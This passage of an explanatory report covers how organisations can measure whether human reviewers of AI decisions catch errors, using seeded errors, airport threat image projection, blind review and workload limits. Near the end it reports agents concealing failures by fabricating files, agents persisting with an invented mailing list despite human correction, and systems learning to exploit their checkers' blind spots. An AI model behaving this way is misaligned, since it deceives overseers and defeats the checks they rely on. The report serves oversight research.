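where p is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose the insurer's reviewers see the 600 claims a day that its risk score selects and change three of them, or 0.5 percent. Very different teams could produce that figure:

| Reviewed claims that are wrong | Catch rate | Correct claims wrongly changed | Override rate |
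|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 100% | None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0% | 1 in 200 | 0.5% |

The second team is perfect, and the third only does harm. For the same reason, the override rate may fall because the AI system has improved or because the reviewers have stopped reading.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and also can't show that they assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This requires more than counting how often reviewers disagree with the system.

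An average can also hide a group of decisions that nobody examines. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which managers weigh up the candidates whom software scores highly, look at some in the middle, and rubber-stamp the rejection of the rest. Their overall override rate might look acceptable. The insurer would learn more from separate rates for approvals and refusals.

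### Seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors among real cases and count how many its reviewers catch, because it knows the right answer to each planted case.

If the insurer's reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, their catch rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 percent. The risk score sends 60 percent of all errors to a reviewer, so the team catches 45 percent of all errors (0.60 × 0.75). On a day with ten wrong claims, an average of 5.5 go uncaught, with a range of 4.8 to 6.4 from the uncertainty in the catch rate alone.

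Reviewers would catch 0.9 more errors a day if their catch rate rose from 75 to 90 percent. They would catch 1.5 more a day at the existing catch rate if a better risk score sent them 80 percent of errors.

Reviewing 40 seeded errors at six minutes each takes only four hours of the team's time. The insurer has to count those hours as part of the workload and remove the seeded errors before they affect a customer.

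Reviewers who suspect everything will do well on such a test, so it should also include correct decisions that look wrong. At the earlier costs of €2,000 for a missed error and €500 for a wrong change, reviewers who catch 4.5 errors a day prevent a loss of €9,000 a day. If they also wrongly changed one in 30 correct claims, they would cause almost €10,000 of harm a day. This team would fail the most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight, which is that the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone.

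### Projected threats at airports

Airport security has an established version of this method, called threat image projection. An X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for the practice: screeners see threats more often, they get feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and their performance can be measured.

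Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. When comparing screeners, about 100 images each gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener.

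The airport projected threat images onto about 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, the insurer would plant errors in about 17 of the 600 claims it reviews each day, and would need about 57 working days to test each of its ten reviewers 100 times. Forty planted errors can be used to estimate how well the team catches errors, but that is only four per reviewer, too few to assess individuals.

The scores also had to predict whether screeners would find real objects. The airport regularly sent people through its checkpoints with hidden weapons or imitation bombs, and screeners with higher projection scores found more of these objects. But screeners found 79 percent of them overall, a lower rate than for projected objects. Seeded errors are therefore good for ranking reviewers and tracking changes over time, but the catch rate they give is probably too high. If the insurer's reviewers catch 75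 percent of seeded errors but only 60 percent of real ones, 6.4 wrong claims get through each day instead of 5.5.

Artificial-looking images explain a little of this. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images to 83 screeners. In almost one in six images, the projected object lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without such images the miss rate at the airport concerned would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

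In Buser and colleagues' data, the average score rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners had seen the same images before. Once the average passed about 90 percent, the test distinguished less well between good screeners and very good ones.

If an insurer builds its tests from old cases, most of the mistakes in them will be ones that a reviewer caught, which are easier to spot. It should add mistakes found through complaints, appeals and random checks.

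### Does seeding also help people catch real errors?

If people miss rare errors partly because they don't expect any, adding more errors should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one of the four experiments, each letter appeared in a tenth of the 150 ordinary displays, and the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a letter, usually the same one.

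| Share of ordinary targets found | Without seeding | With seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of the seeded displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of the seeded displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The second increase could be due to chance. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the seeded displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the lack of improvement. False alarms stayed rare throughout.

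An insurer that seeds only arithmetic mistakes should therefore expect little improvement in spotting misapplied exclusions. The laboratory experiment also seeded a quarter of all displays, far more than the 1 to 4 percent of bags that airports seed. The paper cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection compared with those that hadn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

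Seeding can create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious object isn't a projected test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. They want airports to keep sending testers through security with hidden objects. Offices can run similar tests. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers deliberately supply misleading information.

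### Blind second review and review times

Seeded errors test only for the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other kinds, an organisation can have a second person decide a sample of real cases again, with plenty of time and without seeing the AI system's answer or the first reviewer's. Reid and colleagues recommend working out the right answers for past cases without time pressure, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

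If a second reviewer finds 24 errors and the first had caught 16 of them, the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is about 67 percent. This estimate is too high if some errors are so hard to see that both reviewers miss them, because those errors are not counted.

Blind review takes a lot of time when errors are rare. One in 100 of the insurer's selected claims is wrong, so a second reviewer would have to examine about 4,000 to encounter 40 errors. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 1,300 hours, compared with four hours for 40 seeded errors. The insurer could seed errors every week and run a small blind review a few times a year to find out what kinds of errors to seed.

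Review times are easy to collect but should be read alongside other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers whose times fall while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. A reviewer of insurance claims who goes from six minutes a claim to three may have stopped reading or may have become good at the job. If that person still catches seeded errors, the insurer has no reason to intervene.

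Mitchell and colleagues also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. This too measures reviewers' effort more than how well they catch errors. In Dissanayake's experiment with coding agents, most people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own.

Any of these figures becomes less useful when managers turn it into a target. Someone whose pay depends on review time can leave a file open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, although at a reliability of 0.7 those scores partly reflect luck.

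For AI agents, whose mistakes may build up over many steps, Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers understand what the agents did. Reviewers receive the record of a finished task and reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in. The organisation then scores them on their accuracy, their speed and any handovers between agents that they missed. A reviewer who can't reconstruct a finished task at leisure probably didn't understand it while approving it.

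### Finding the cause of a low catch rate

Two teams with the same poor score may need opposite remedies. The framework from Gaube and colleagues describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. It names three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention, which can serve as a checklist when reviewers miss too much:

| Condition | How it might fail at the insurer | Possible repair |
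|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The file contains a summary but not the policy | Attach the policy |
| The reviewer can notice it | The decisive clause is on page 40 | Mark the clause, allow more time |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The reviewer misunderstands the exclusion | Training and written standards |
| The reviewer is able to act | A manager discourages overrides | Protect the reviewer's authority |
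| Intervention still works | The customer has already cancelled the operation | Review before the decision takes effect |

Training would help with only one of these failures. Seeded errors can help the insurer tell them apart if it asks reviewers afterwards what they saw and why they approved the claim.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other. The exercise didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors, and the framework lists how to evaluate oversight as an unsolved problem.

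### Setting a load limit from measured results

Once an organisation knows how its reviewers' catch rate changes with workload, it can set a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier, and slow or pause its agents when reviewers reach it. Reid and colleagues propose these limits in an August 2026 report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The report also recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per item, escalations, overrides and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

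Suppose tests show that the insurer's reviewers miss noticeably more errors after 60 standard claims a day, so the insurer makes 60 the limit. On a day when the risk score selects 800 claims, the ten reviewers would take 600, starting with the most urgent. The decisions on the other 200 would wait for review instead of taking effect unread. The insurer might set a lower limit for complicated medical refusals than for small bills.

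Pausing works best when the organisation's own agents create the work. If a company pauses an agent that rewrites old software, the queue stops growing, with few other effects. If the insurer pauses its claims system, customers keep submitting claims and wait longer, unless the insurer also uses something like Naito's proposed intake caps. Reid and colleagues drew on research and conversations with companies, but they don't recommend a specific load or report a trial of such a limit.

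The limit should act automatically because, as the same report warns, reviewers can be overloaded long before any visible failure.

### Do agents wear down their overseers' skills?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an AI system's work can make people worse at reviewing: "oversight degrades the overseer". As with Bainbridge's plant operators, skills fade without use, and people come to rely on shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

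The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simple explanations, which make careful review even less likely. Each step is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate the whole loop in a deployed system.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts once the user consents, often over many steps. That difference may make adaptation harder, but people could still adapt. Evidence on lost skills is still limited. The Polish colonoscopy study, which is among the most direct, had no comparison group.

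### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Breaks are among the best-supported ways to improve review. Half an hour's rest restored performance in Mackworth's clock test, and CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more after only ten minutes. Detection initially fell by 2 percent, then declined faster. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

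A break can restore a reviewer's usual catch rate but can't raise it further, and breaks probably matter less for people who work at their own pace. Rotating reviewers between tasks is meant to help in the same way, but there is less direct evidence for it in office work. The insurer could test both by comparing catch rates on seeded errors before and after a break or a change of task.

Forcing people to slow down has worked poorly in laboratory experiments. In studies that the probe-trial paper reviews, a compulsory delay before answering did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets, and neither did an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. The patent examiners did better with more hours, but they could use that time to search for evidence, rather than just having to wait before answering.

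Evidence is also mixed on whether it helps to have reviewers judge before they see the AI system's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to keep people from anchoring on the machine's conclusion, but it didn't help in the heart-sound study. Judging first also takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Having reviewers judge claims before they see the AI system's answer may be more useful as a measurement. The insurer could do this on a random tenth of the reviewed claims, showing the answer only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. If reviewers agree with the system on 99 percent of claims when they see its answer first and on 94 percent when they don't, seeing the answer changes their decision on about one claim in 20. An unhurried second review of the disagreements would show how often the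 system was right.

Reviewing an agent's plan instead of every step reduces the number of approvals and gives the reviewer something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but nobody has shown that they catch more errors this way. A plan also can't show what the agent will actually do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, so someone or something still has to compare the finished work with the raw record. They suggest presenting completed changes in related batches, so that a reviewer can see what was done as well as what was planned.

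To preserve skills, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to reserve some decisions for people, and Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to practise regularly without AI. Neither paper cites a trial showing that this preserves the catch rate. But if each of the insurer's reviewers decided three claims a day from scratch, at ten minutes each, it would take only 7 percent of their time. Together, they would also produce 30 independent decisions a day to compare with the AI system's answers.

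A second AI system can check every decision without fatigue. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The main danger is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of ordinary errors, but half of the insurer's errors come from a clause that both models misread. The checker would then catch only 40 percent of all errors, though a test that used only ordinary errors would show 80 percent.

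Using another company's model as the checker helps, but not always. Reid and colleagues describe a group of agents built on different companies' models. One agent invented a mailing list, and the others picked it up from shared files and kept treating it as real despite repeated human correction. A checker that works from the original documents rather than the first system's notes would be less prone to this kind of error. If developers train an AI system to score well with its checker, the system may also learn to exploit the checker's blind spots.

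The insurer can measure the overlap before it relies on a checker. It should run the checker on real mistakes by the first system, including those that reached customers, and on a sample of correct decisions to count false alarms. It should also give the same cases to its reviewers, because the checker helps more if it catches errors the reviewers miss, and separate catch rates don't show whether it does.
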